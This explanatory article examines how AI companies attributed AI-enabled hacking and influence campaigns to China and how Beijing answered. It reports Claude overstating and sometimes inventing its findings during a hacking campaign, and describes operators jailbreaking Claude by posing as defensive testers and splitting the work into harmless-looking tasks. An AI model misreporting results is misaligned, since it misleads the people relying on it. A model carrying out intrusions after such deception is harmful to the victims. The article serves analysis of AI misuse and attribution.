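# Chinese government denials of reports on AI-enabled hacking and influence campaigns

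## How companies attribute AI misuse to China and how Beijing answers

Since 2023, the American companies Microsoft, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) have published reports saying that people in China, or working for Chinese bodies, used artificial intelligence (AI) for hacking or covert propaganda. Foreign ministry spokespeople in Beijing and China's embassy in Washington have at different times called these reports "groundless".

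The dispute is over attribution, a judgement about who carried out an operation and for whom. It involves separate questions of whether the activity happened, whether it came from China, and whether the Chinese state directed it. A company can be right about the first two and wrong about the third.

### What an AI company can and cannot see

An AI company usually runs its model on computers it controls, so its investigators can read a suspect's prompts and the model's answers. They also have the account details, payment data, the internet addresses the user connected from, the hours of use and the language. Such access is unusual for an investigator. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, a standard scholarly account, observe that the code used in a break-in rarely reveals motive. Prompts often reveal it because users have to tell the model what they want, though they can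 lie.

An AI company mostly sees only what happens on its own servers. If someone asks its model for a script to break into a mail server, the company has the script. It does not know whether the script ran, whether the victim's defences stopped it or what the intruder took, unless the results come back through the model. It also cannot see who the user works for, because orders and salaries go through other channels.

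Timing and language are weaker evidence of where hackers are based than they seem. When US prosecutors indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army in 2014, they showed that the hackers' servers were active during Shanghai business hours and quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Rid and Buchanan cite this as a typical clue and add that such patterns are easy to fake, as are traces of language. Even genuine working hours only narrow down the location, because Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia all share Beijing's time.

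### From China-origin to state-sponsored

Claims about China come in three strengths. *China-origin* means the users were in or from China. *China-linked* means they had ties to a Chinese body, such as a company, university or military unit. *State-sponsored* means the state directed or paid for the work.

In a hypothetical case, someone asks a chatbot, in simplified Chinese, to write English posts mocking a Taiwanese minister and to repair a script that scans her ministry's mail server. He works from nine to six Beijing time and connects through a relay service that hides his IP address. A contractor in Singapore could leave the same traces. To call the account China-origin, the company that runs the chatbot needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as a Chengdu IP address exposed when the relay fails, along with a Chinese phone number and bank card linked to the account.

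The user might then upload his weekly work report for polishing, and it might carry the name of a Chengdu firm that sells "public opinion services" to the police. If the AI company can match the man to the firm from a separate source, the account is China-linked. Rid and Buchanan describe a real investigation of this type that the security company CrowdStrike carried out in 2014. A researcher traced the online handle "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping, found his photo album, and matched pictures in a folder called "office" to the Shanghai headquarters of an army signals unit.

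It is still unclear whether the police ordered the posts, because the firm may have had a private client or been making samples to win a contract. Proving state sponsorship takes a contract, a payment, a tasking message, an intercepted call or a witness. Prosecutors sometimes claim to have such evidence. In March 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* announced charges against eight employees of a Chinese contractor, i-Soon, and two officials who, prosecutors alleged, directed the hacks. An AI company will seldom hold evidence of that kind unless a user pastes it into the chat. Rid and Buchanan conclude that states with strong intelligence agencies can attribute better than even very capable companies, because they can add intercepts and human sources to the technical traces.

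A hacker's nationality is a particularly poor guide to who ordered an attack. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine used in an attack from the person who carries it out and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's hypothetical example, a Chinese citizen in Greece attacks a Pentagon computer through an old woman's computer in Arkansas. He belongs to a Russian crime gang whose boss dines with a Russian intelligence officer. Describing the hacker as "from China" would be accurate but misleading about who was responsible for the attack.

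### Confidence levels and withheld evidence

Analysts often attach a confidence level to a judgement, usually on a scale from US intelligence that the security company Sophos has adapted. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* defines high confidence as consistent, good reporting from several sources, with few gaps and little potential for deception. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but thinly corroborated. Low confidence means it is fragmentary, dated or of doubtful reliability. These levels are not measured probabilities, and Sophos warns that even high-confidence judgements might be wrong. The scale also has critics inside US intelligence. A paper approved for release by ODNI (2024), the office that oversees the agencies, calls for serious thought about refining or replacing it.

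A confidence level applies to only one claim. A company's "high confidence" that an account's users live in China does not show how sure it is that a ministry pays them. Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as analysts move from technical questions to political ones, so a single confidence level for a whole report hides how uncertain its weakest claim is. Governments disclose little more than companies do. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, found that the states it studied mentioned technical evidence only occasionally and gave levels of confidence or likelihood in a few instances.

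Companies may withhold evidence because publishing it can compromise sources and methods, and exposed operators react quickly. When the security company Kaspersky published its findings on a Spanish-language spying operation in February 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour, according to Rid and Buchanan. AI companies have further reasons for caution, since their best evidence is their customers' private conversations, and describing the signs that gave one user away helps others avoid detection.

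Companies lose credibility when they keep their evidence secret. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an accusation more believable, lets other analysts improve on it and helps defenders protect other networks. Security firms therefore often release indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, so that outsiders can look for the same intruder. But normally only the user and the company have the chat logs, so readers have to trust the company, and a spokesperson who says there is no evidence runs little risk that anyone will publish a log that contains it.

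### How a denial is made

The foreign ministry holds a regular press conference in Beijing on weekdays. A denial there normally begins with a reporter's question, so the absence of one may only mean that nobody asked. On 16 June 2023 the news agency AFP asked the spokesperson, Wang Wenbin, whether he was aware of a report by Mandiant, an American security firm owned by Google, and whether it was accurate. The report said that suspected China-backed hackers had broken into hundreds of organisations. Wang's answer is in the official transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on June 16, 2023* (2023). State media ask such questions too. *Global Times*, a party newspaper, raised the hacking group APT31 in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2024* (2024). A question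 from state media suggests, but does not prove, that the ministry wanted to answer.

The transcript is the best record of a briefing, but it is edited and leaves out a February 2026 exchange about OpenAI. Translations also differ. In the ministry's English, Wang accused American security firms of fabrication, saying they were "making up reports" about foreign cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *China calls Google's hacking claims 'far-fetched and unprofessional'* (2023) quotes him as saying that the firms "continue to churn out reports", which is closer to a complaint about volume.

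Versions of a Chinese denial also differed in March 2025, after US prosecutors had charged 12 Chinese nationals, including the i-Soon employees. *China rejects US groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the spokesperson Lin Jian compared the United States to a thief crying "stop thief". The phrase does not appear in the English text that the ministry posted a day later, so anyone quoting a denial word for word should name the version.

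When a reporter asks the Chinese embassy in Washington for comment, a press officer emails a few lines, as happened with Microsoft in 2024. There is usually no official transcript, so the statement is available only in the articles that quote it, which often use just a phrase.

### The stock reply, before and without AI

Most of the wording in Beijing's denials is older than the AI reports. When the United States and its allies jointly condemned Chinese hacking in July 2021, Beijing dismissed "groundless accusations out of thin air" and charged that Washington behaved worse, which Beecroft (2021) described as its standard response. Later replies draw on the same few elements.

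Chinese officials sometimes respond that they are unaware of an allegation. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on June 9, 2023* (2023), Wang began his answer to a question about an alleged Chinese spy base in Cuba with "I am not aware of what you mentioned", then called the United States "the global champion of hacking". Officials also point to a lack of evidence. At the briefing where he dismissed Mandiant's report as "far-fetched and unprofessional" without addressing any of its specific findings, Wang also complained that the European Commission had yet to show any evidence against the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE.

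Lin Jian's reply to the indictments of March 2025 was even shorter. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025), he rejected the "groundless" accusations and called the United States the number one "hacking empire". He did not mention i-Soon or the two officials, although an indictment names people and acts that a government could check.

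Beijing gave its fullest answer after August 2025, when the United States and its partners issued an advisory on "Salt Typhoon", their name for hackers who had penetrated telecoms networks. The advisory tied the campaign to the Chinese state and named three entities. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), Guo Jiakun said that China "always opposes and fights hacking activities in accordance with the law", then turned to American surveillance. He did not address the three entities. He also cited US media reports that hackers had exploited a "backdoor" built for American eavesdropping. This is a concession of sorts, because it implies that the intrusion happened and leaves only the hackers' identity in dispute.

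Public denials may also differ from what officials say in private. The Record's *China accuses NSA of launching cyberattacks on Asian Winter Games* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that, at a secret meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials acknowledged hacks of US infrastructure. This account is second-hand and concerns a different campaign, so it cannot settle any of the AI cases, but it does mean that Beijing publicly calling an accusation "groundless" is weaker evidence that nothing happened. Beijing's public position has not changed. In August 2026, after US law enforcement disrupted domains it linked to Chinese state hackers, Beijing warned Washington against "smearing" China, according to CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026).

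### China's counter-accusations and the Harbin Games

Beijing also makes attributions of its own, one of which involves AI. On 3 April 2025, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published its findings on cyberattacks around the Asian Winter Games, which Harbin had hosted that February. NetEase's *官方披露!哈尔滨亚冬会遭境外攻击27万次* (2025) reproduces the text. The centre counted 270,167 attacks from abroad on the Games' systems, 63 percent of them from US addresses. The Netherlands was the largest source of attacks on infrastructure in the surrounding province, with almost 38 million, including 32.5 million from a single address that is partly masked in the text. The centre "highly suspected" US government backing and did not mention AI.

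These figures show only where the machines were. The centre wrote that US agencies often work through rented European servers, so an address in one country is weak evidence of who is using it. It also reported that many of the attacks it blocked came from DigitalOcean, a commercial cloud host. Its case for American backing therefore depends on methods, tools, timing and language, none of which it described in enough detail for anyone else to test. That day, in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Concerning Cyber Attacks from Abroad* (2025), Guo called "the U.S. and its individual allies" the main source of the attacks.

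Twelve days later the suspicion became an accusation when Harbin police put three alleged operatives of the US National Security Agency (NSA) on a wanted list, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police put 3 US operatives on wanted list over cyberattacks* (2025). Cui wrote in the state newspaper *China Daily* that AI had "most likely" assisted the attacks (*Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks*, 2025). Zhou Hongyi, founder of 360, a Chinese security company that took part in the investigation, said the attackers had used AI to find vulnerabilities and plan their tools. He also said AI had clearly generated some of the attack code, but the article contains no code.

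Official sources confirm only part of the claim. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China Issuing Warrants for U.S. Agents* (2025), Lin Jian said outright that the US government had attacked the Games, but he did not mention AI. The AI part of the claim comes from 360, speaking through state media.

In *哈尔滨公安通缉3名美国特工* (2025), a Chinese newspaper's digest of agency reports, 360's investigators describe familiar tracing methods, such as following odd traffic, tool names and failed relays. They add that most such attackers rest at weekends and over Christmas, which suggests that hacking is their job. US prosecutors made the same argument about Shanghai office hours, and such patterns are just as easy to fake here. The virus centre's count peaked on Saturday 8 February, while *China Daily* put the NSA's peak on Monday 3 February. Neither newspaper explained how investigators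 separated the NSA's attacks from other attackers'.

In February 2024, the American security firm SentinelOne argued that earlier Chinese accusations of US hacking lacked technical evidence. It said they recycled leaked US documents until 2023 and afterwards often appeared in state media without a technical report. It singled out the review of US cyberattacks that Wang had cited against Mandiant, because fewer than a third of the review's nearly 150 citations came from Chinese security firms. SentinelOne suspected that secrecy laws stop those firms from publishing more. SentinelOne competes with some of them and wrote before the Harbin case, but The Record also complained of missing technical detail in that case. Antiy, one of the Chinese firms criticised, objected in *Fight Against the Bald Eagle in the Fog* that SentinelOne had not answered the substance of its analyses.

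Outsiders could check one Chinese claim. In *Volt Typhoon* (2024), the virus centre called the evidence behind a US attribution insufficient and linked the group to ransomware criminals instead. It relied partly on research by the American firm Trellix, which told The Record that the centre had used its work "to support a false conclusion". Guo repeated the ransomware claim more than a year later in his Salt Typhoon reply. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* describes how such material passes from the virus centre to English-language state media and then into government briefings. China has continued to make accusations, and in October 2025 it accused the NSA of hacking its National Time Service Center, Fortune (2025) reported.

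### The distillation dispute of September 2026

The word "groundless" appeared again in September 2026, in a dispute that is easy to confuse with those over hacking and influence campaigns. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. The accusation, which named six companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba, concerns copying rather than hacking or fake accounts. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

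China's commerce ministry called US charges against Chinese AI firms groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its spokesperson called distillation common practice and did not deny that Chinese firms distil American models. The spokesperson also said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

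## Anthropic's November 2025 report on a hacking campaign run with Claude

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to hack companies and government agencies, with only occasional human involvement. The AI use it described went well beyond the modest use that Microsoft had reported among Chinese hackers in 2024. The next day, China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

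### The campaign as Anthropic described it

Anthropic published a blog post and a 13-page report, both titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In the blog post, the company said it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and its investigators had spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. They labelled the group behind the operation GTG-1002.

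The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Few of the attempts worked. In the longer report, Anthropic said it had validated "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run software tools as well as write programs. Human operators picked the targets and built a framework that split each operation into small technical jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude at once. Each job looked harmless on its own. The operators also claimed to work for a security firm doing defensive tests, and for a while this got them past Claude's safeguards. Claude then mapped the victims' systems, looked for weaknesses, gathered passwords, sorted stolen data by intelligence value and kept notes so that another operator could take over. The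 human operators decided when to break in and which data to take.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

However, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

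Anthropic also got one of its most striking numbers wrong. Its blog post originally gave the speed of the attack as "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", so the first figure was probably hundreds of times too high. Several requests a second is still faster than a person can work, so the correction does not undermine the case that the attack was automated.

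### Evidence for the hacking and for Claude's share of it

Anthropic's account is most convincing as evidence that the activity took place. The company described each phase of the operation and included embarrassing details, such as how the hackers fooled Claude. If it had invented the story, the victims and authorities it said it had notified could have exposed it.

The number of successful break-ins is harder to judge. Anthropic sees only Claude's side of an intrusion, and Claude was reporting successes that had not happened. A log in which Claude says it found a working password is therefore weak evidence of a break-in. The victims' records could confirm which break-ins succeeded, but Anthropic named no victims and did not explain how it had validated the intrusions.

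Anthropic did not say what it was counting when it gave the 80 to 90 percent figure. It derived the share from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. If it was counting actions, the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because an ordinary scanning program also performs nearly all the actions in a scan.

In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the person spent five to twenty minutes. People's share of the time in these examples was about 1 to 14 percent, mostly below Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic did not say whether its estimate includes the work people did beforehand to build the framework.

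The total number of human decisions depends on what counts as a campaign. If each of the thirty targets was a separate campaign, four to six decisions for each would add up to 120 to 180, though attempts that failed early would have needed fewer.

### The missing grounds for naming China

Anthropic published no grounds for naming China. It assessed "with high confidence" in the blog post that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, and stated this as fact in the longer report. Neither document contains the users' location, language, working hours, payment details or internet addresses, or connects the group to hackers whom other security companies already track. Neither includes indicators of compromise, and Anthropic did not explain why.

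Anthropic may well have good evidence that the users were in China, because it had access to their accounts. But it gave a single confidence level for the whole attribution, so readers cannot tell whether it was as sure of the state's role as of the users' location.

Some of the published details fit espionage. The hackers targeted government agencies and major companies and had Claude sort stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic believed they also handed their access to other teams, and it mentioned no ransom demand. But criminals also pass on access, and other countries besides China spy on government agencies and chemical companies.

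The tools are even less help in identifying the hackers. Investigators can sometimes connect an intrusion to a known group through its custom malware, but these hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools that anyone can download. They built the framework that connected those tools to Claude, but Anthropic published none of the framework's code.

### Lin Jian's reply

A Bloomberg reporter raised the case in the last exchange of the ministry's briefing on 14 November (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025, official English transcript). The reporter said that Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group "with a high degree of confidence" and asked for comment. The reporter also wrongly described the campaign as one against Anthropic; the hackers had used Anthropic's product against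 other organisations.

Lin Jian answered, "I'm not familiar with the specifics you mentioned." He said China had often made its position clear on "this kind of groundless accusations that has no evidence". He added that China opposes hacking, fights it in accordance with the law, and rejects "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity".

He did not rebut any particular finding, mention Claude or the thirty targets, or say whether the hacking had happened. His unfamiliarity with the case is plausible, because Anthropic had published its report only the day before. But someone who does not know the specifics is in no position to say that there is no evidence. His words "this kind of" avoid this problem by making the reply about a whole class of accusations.

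Lin had opened his previous answer the same way. Asked about American scrutiny of the bank Morgan Stanley over a Chinese mining company's share offering, he said he was not familiar with the commercial activities in question, then called the related allegation of forced labour in Xinjiang a lie.

The key sentence also repeated an earlier reply almost exactly. In December 2024 another spokesperson, Mao Ning, was responding to the US Treasury's statement that a Chinese state-sponsored hacker had got into its workstations. *US Treasury's hacking accusation unfounded, China opposes disinformation out of political purposes* (Xin, 2024) quotes her in English as referring to "unfounded accusations lacking evidence". The two English versions are probably translations of the same stock phrase in Chinese.

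News reports changed the meaning a little more. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) paraphrases Lin as objecting to accusations without evidence. This is milder than "groundless", because an accusation made without evidence may still be true. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a Malaysian reprint of a *New York Times* story, instead overstates his denial by calling the accusation "a claim refuted by China". Lin rejected the claim, but to refute it he would have had to show that it was false.

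### Critics outside China

Much of the doubt outside China was about what the AI had done rather than China's alleged involvement. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, independent security researchers questioned whether coding agents make unprecedented automated attacks possible. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* also reported scepticism among cybersecurity critics.

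Someone can make this objection, that Claude did little that existing tools could not do, and still accept that Chinese state hackers used it. Anthropic's own description of standard tools, frequent errors and human approval at important steps gives the sceptics some support. But Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, took the campaign as real and argued that its speed and scale help hackers who care more about breaking into everything than about staying hidden. If he is right, Claude's mistakes matter less, because a hacker with thirty targets can fail against many of them and still break into some.

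Complaints about missing evidence bear on the attribution to China. Without indicators or named victims, nobody outside Anthropic, including the Chinese government, can confirm or contradict it. Researchers can object to these omissions without suggesting another culprit. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that respected experts had taken the report as a warning to invest in defence, while other experts had questions.

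Other critics distrusted Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, the AI scientist at Meta, publicly disagreed with the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. He objected that such alarms would help lead to regulation of open-source models.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in promoting Claude. It ended its report by arguing that the abilities that helped the hackers make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and it advised security teams to experiment with AI. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that by September 2026 Anthropic was planning to offer shares to the public.

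A wish to advertise Claude would give Anthropic more reason to exaggerate Claude's abilities than to blame China. But Anthropic also has an interest in policy towards China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for continued restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to the country (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). These interests are a good reason to ask for the evidence behind the attribution, though they do not make it wrong.

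### Who accepted the attribution

Some commentators accepted Anthropic's account. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* attributes the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers without qualification and changes "roughly 30" targets to "30+ organizations". The article is a response to Anthropic's announcement, so it is not a second source.

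The American non-profit MITRE was more cautious. Its catalogue of hacking methods, MITRE ATT&CK, lists GTG-1002 as "a likely China nexus espionage actor". "Likely" expresses doubt that is absent from Anthropic's longer report, and "China nexus" is closer in meaning to China-linked than to state-sponsored. MITRE did not explain its wording. Its entry does not independently confirm Anthropic's account, because the technical details closely follow Anthropic's and every technique listed carries the same reference.

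Anthropic said that it had notified the authorities and shared information, but this does not show that they reached the same conclusion about China.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months later, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It calls the earlier case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", and that passage no longer uses the phrase "high confidence" or names China. This may be loose drafting rather than a retreat. Elsewhere, the report refers to a previously reported group as "GTG-10002", apparently GTG-1002 with an extra zero.

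More importantly, Anthropic wrote in the report that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI lets individuals do work that used to take a state's resources. In 2025 it had called GTG-1002 well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and had compared the scale of its work to that of nation-state campaigns. Anthropic never said that it had inferred state sponsorship from these traits, but readers who did now have reason to drop that inference.

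The report also contains several new Chinese cases, with more published evidence than Anthropic gave for GTG-1002. The case most similar to GTG-1002 is GTG-10007, an espionage operation that targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic said the operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at the Chinese security firm Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. CyberScoop, a trade publication, described the operation as "run by Chinese undergraduates", although Anthropic had identified only two students in a larger group.

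These details make a good case that GTG-10007 was of Chinese origin. They do not show that the state was involved, and Anthropic did not say that the state had directed the work. The group collected material that matched state intelligence priorities and probed foreign government networks. Yet Anthropic also said that the group's hands-on intrusions were exclusively against victims inside China, which would be surprising for hackers assigned to foreign espionage. Whether all the victims were inside China is not entirely clear, because Anthropic reported in the same account that the group retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

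Anthropic's evidence of state ties is better in its surveillance cases. It connected one set of accounts, GTG-14021, to municipal police and a local state security bureau. Users of those accounts queried a government surveillance database, tracked dissidents abroad and wrote a manual for using AI that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. In GTG-14020, which compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures, one user disclosed being an information security officer for the Chinese state. Readers still have to trust Anthropic's account of the chats, but such evidence could support a claim of state involvement, and Anthropic published nothing like it for GTG-1002.

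In another surveillance case, GTG-14022, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients rather than a state body. It had not split its attribution of GTG-1002 in this way.

Anthropic was similarly cautious in two weapons cases. It said it could not attribute work on an anti-torpedo system to a specific entity, though it thought the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer. A second user built targeting software and changed its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. Anthropic used account data and content flagged by its safeguards to link this user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. It did not list China among the places where the report's nine covert influence operations originated.

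Anthropic could have published the kind of detail about GTG-1002 that it gave about a Russian group in the same report. For that group, it published indicators of compromise, named the malware and gave an operator's online handle. It also said its attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group.

Beijing made two statements around that time that are easy to mistake for replies to the September report. On 9 September, the day before Anthropic published, China rejected the US government's advisory on distillation, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Anthropic's report made similar accusations, and news coverage conflated them with hacking. An early version of Reuters' story, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), describes Chinese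 AI firms trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities. A later version, Vicens and Baptista's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (2026), calls these efforts "hacking attempts".

Castillo and Chan reported that on 14 September the foreign ministry was asked about an essay in which Anthropic's Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. The ministry answered that all parties should work together on AI.

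## OpenAI's reports on Chinese use of ChatGPT, 2025 and 2026

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly disclosed that Chinese hackers had used ChatGPT. Between June 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI published four reports that included Chinese cases, many of them influence operations. Outsiders can check influence operations more easily than hacking because the posts have to be public to reach an audience, and OpenAI could often match text in its logs to posts on X or TikTok. It had more trouble showing who employed the people behind the prompts, and its claims about this were usually weaker than those in the headlines.

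### June 2025: "Sneer Review" and its paperwork

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten operations. OpenAI judged that four of them "likely had a Chinese origin".

In one of the four, which OpenAI named "Sneer Review", the operators had ChatGPT write short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu for TikTok, X and other sites. One account would post and others would reply to make the post look popular. The operators generated dozens of comments attacking *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, and then a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. They also targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan, with a TikTok video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI had seen the operators generate 220 comments, and the video showed 199.

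Those numbers leave little doubt that the activity took place, but a performance review that the operators had ChatGPT write is better evidence of how they organised it. The review described how they set up and ran the operation, including timelines, target platforms and routine tasks such as logging in to each account to check that it worked. OpenAI found that the accounts behaved much as the review described. People write performance reviews for a boss, so somebody was probably supervising the work. The operators also had little reason to fake the review, since they did not expect an American company to read it.

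But the review does not identify the boss, and the other clues point to different parts of the Chinese state. One user claimed to work for the Propaganda Department, a claim OpenAI could not verify. Another document was a police-style essay on self-discipline and Xi Jinping's teachings about the rule of law. Private companies also produce this sort of paperwork. The same report describes Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing company whose operators used ChatGPT to write comments praising President Marcos and then to draft sales pitches and statistics about the campaign.

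A performance review is also poor evidence of success, since its author wants to look good. OpenAI instead judged the operation's reach by public counts of likes, views and followers. Two TikTok videos got 25,000 likes in total and the main X account's tweets typically got about 10,000 views, but the operation's two Facebook pages had no followers. On the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far their content spreads, OpenAI put Sneer Review at the low end of 3, and only on the assumption that the likes and views were genuine. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said of the operations in the report that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes", according to Bond (2025), in *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*.

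In another Chinese case, "VAGue Focus", the operators posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, mostly during mainland office hours, and described their own news outlets and consultancy as fronts for collecting intelligence. Bond reported that they also generated marketing materials for fake social media campaigns and for "social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources". Officials do not normally need marketing materials, so these operators may have been contractors looking for customers.

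China's foreign ministry said there was "no basis" for OpenAI's claims, Tong reported for Reuters. An unnamed spokesperson added that China had consistently opposed the misuse of AI, but did not address the TikTok comments, which were public. Reuters did not say whether the ministry replied at a briefing or in writing. The ministry's official transcript for the day after the report came out, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 6, 2025* (2025), contains no question about OpenAI.

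Some coverage made a stronger accusation than OpenAI did. A photo caption on Bond's story describes the four operations as "likely run by the Chinese government", while the story reports only that they likely originated in China.

### October 2025: overlap with known hackers

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes the best outside support for any of the company's Chinese hacking cases. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study from that edition, describes accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and scripts. Their activity overlapped with that of hacking groups that two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, already tracked. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic published no such connection for GTG-1002. The overlap strengthens the case that these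 were real hackers, but OpenAI had weaker grounds for tying them to the Chinese state, saying that the activity had "hallmarks consistent with PRC intelligence requirements".

In *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025), OpenAI described an influence operation that criticised Vietnam's environmental record in the South China Sea, but called the accounts only "potentially affiliated" with a campaign from China. Other users appeared to be doing surveillance. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a suspected Chinese government user tried to find out who was funding an X account critical of Beijing, and that another user wanted to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia.

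### February 2026: the "cyber special operations" account

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published on 25 February 2026, contains its most detailed Chinese case. The case concerns one ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement".

In mid-October 2025, days before Sanae Takaichi became Japan's prime minister, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against her. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user wanted to spread negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger over US tariffs, and send Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user had ChatGPT polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead with other tools after the refusal.

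The status report listed hashtags that the operators claimed to have launched, including one that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for this hashtag and found small numbers of posts using it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art site, starting in late October. The posts carried memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the harm US tariffs were doing to Japanese farming. Many of the accounts were also created in late October. In November, a second hashtag with the same meaning in more natural Japanese appeared alongside the same memes. One YouTube channel used both hashtags for versions of the same video.

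The user is unlikely to have been an onlooker who saw the posts and pretended to run them, because the user proposed the campaign's themes about two weeks before the posts that OpenAI found. The themes alone are not conclusive, since Takaichi's critics in Japan could have thought of them too. But together with such a rare hashtag, they make a good case that the user was involved or worked with people who were.

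OpenAI checked several of the user's other claims in the same way. The user described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal information. Those words form the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. The user also described faking the death of the dissident Jie Lijian with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone, and Voice of America had reported a hoax matching that description in 2023. An outsider could have learned about either from public sources. That explanation is less convincing for the user's claim about fake accounts in the names of leading dissidents on Bluesky, a social network. OpenAI's investigators found five accounts there that impersonated the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024.

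OpenAI acknowledged that it could neither prove nor disprove many of the user's other claims, such as those about operators who posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident and about forged documents from an American county court. Its estimate that the effort employed at least hundreds of people also depends on the user's reports, one of which gave a figure of 300 operators for the user's own province.

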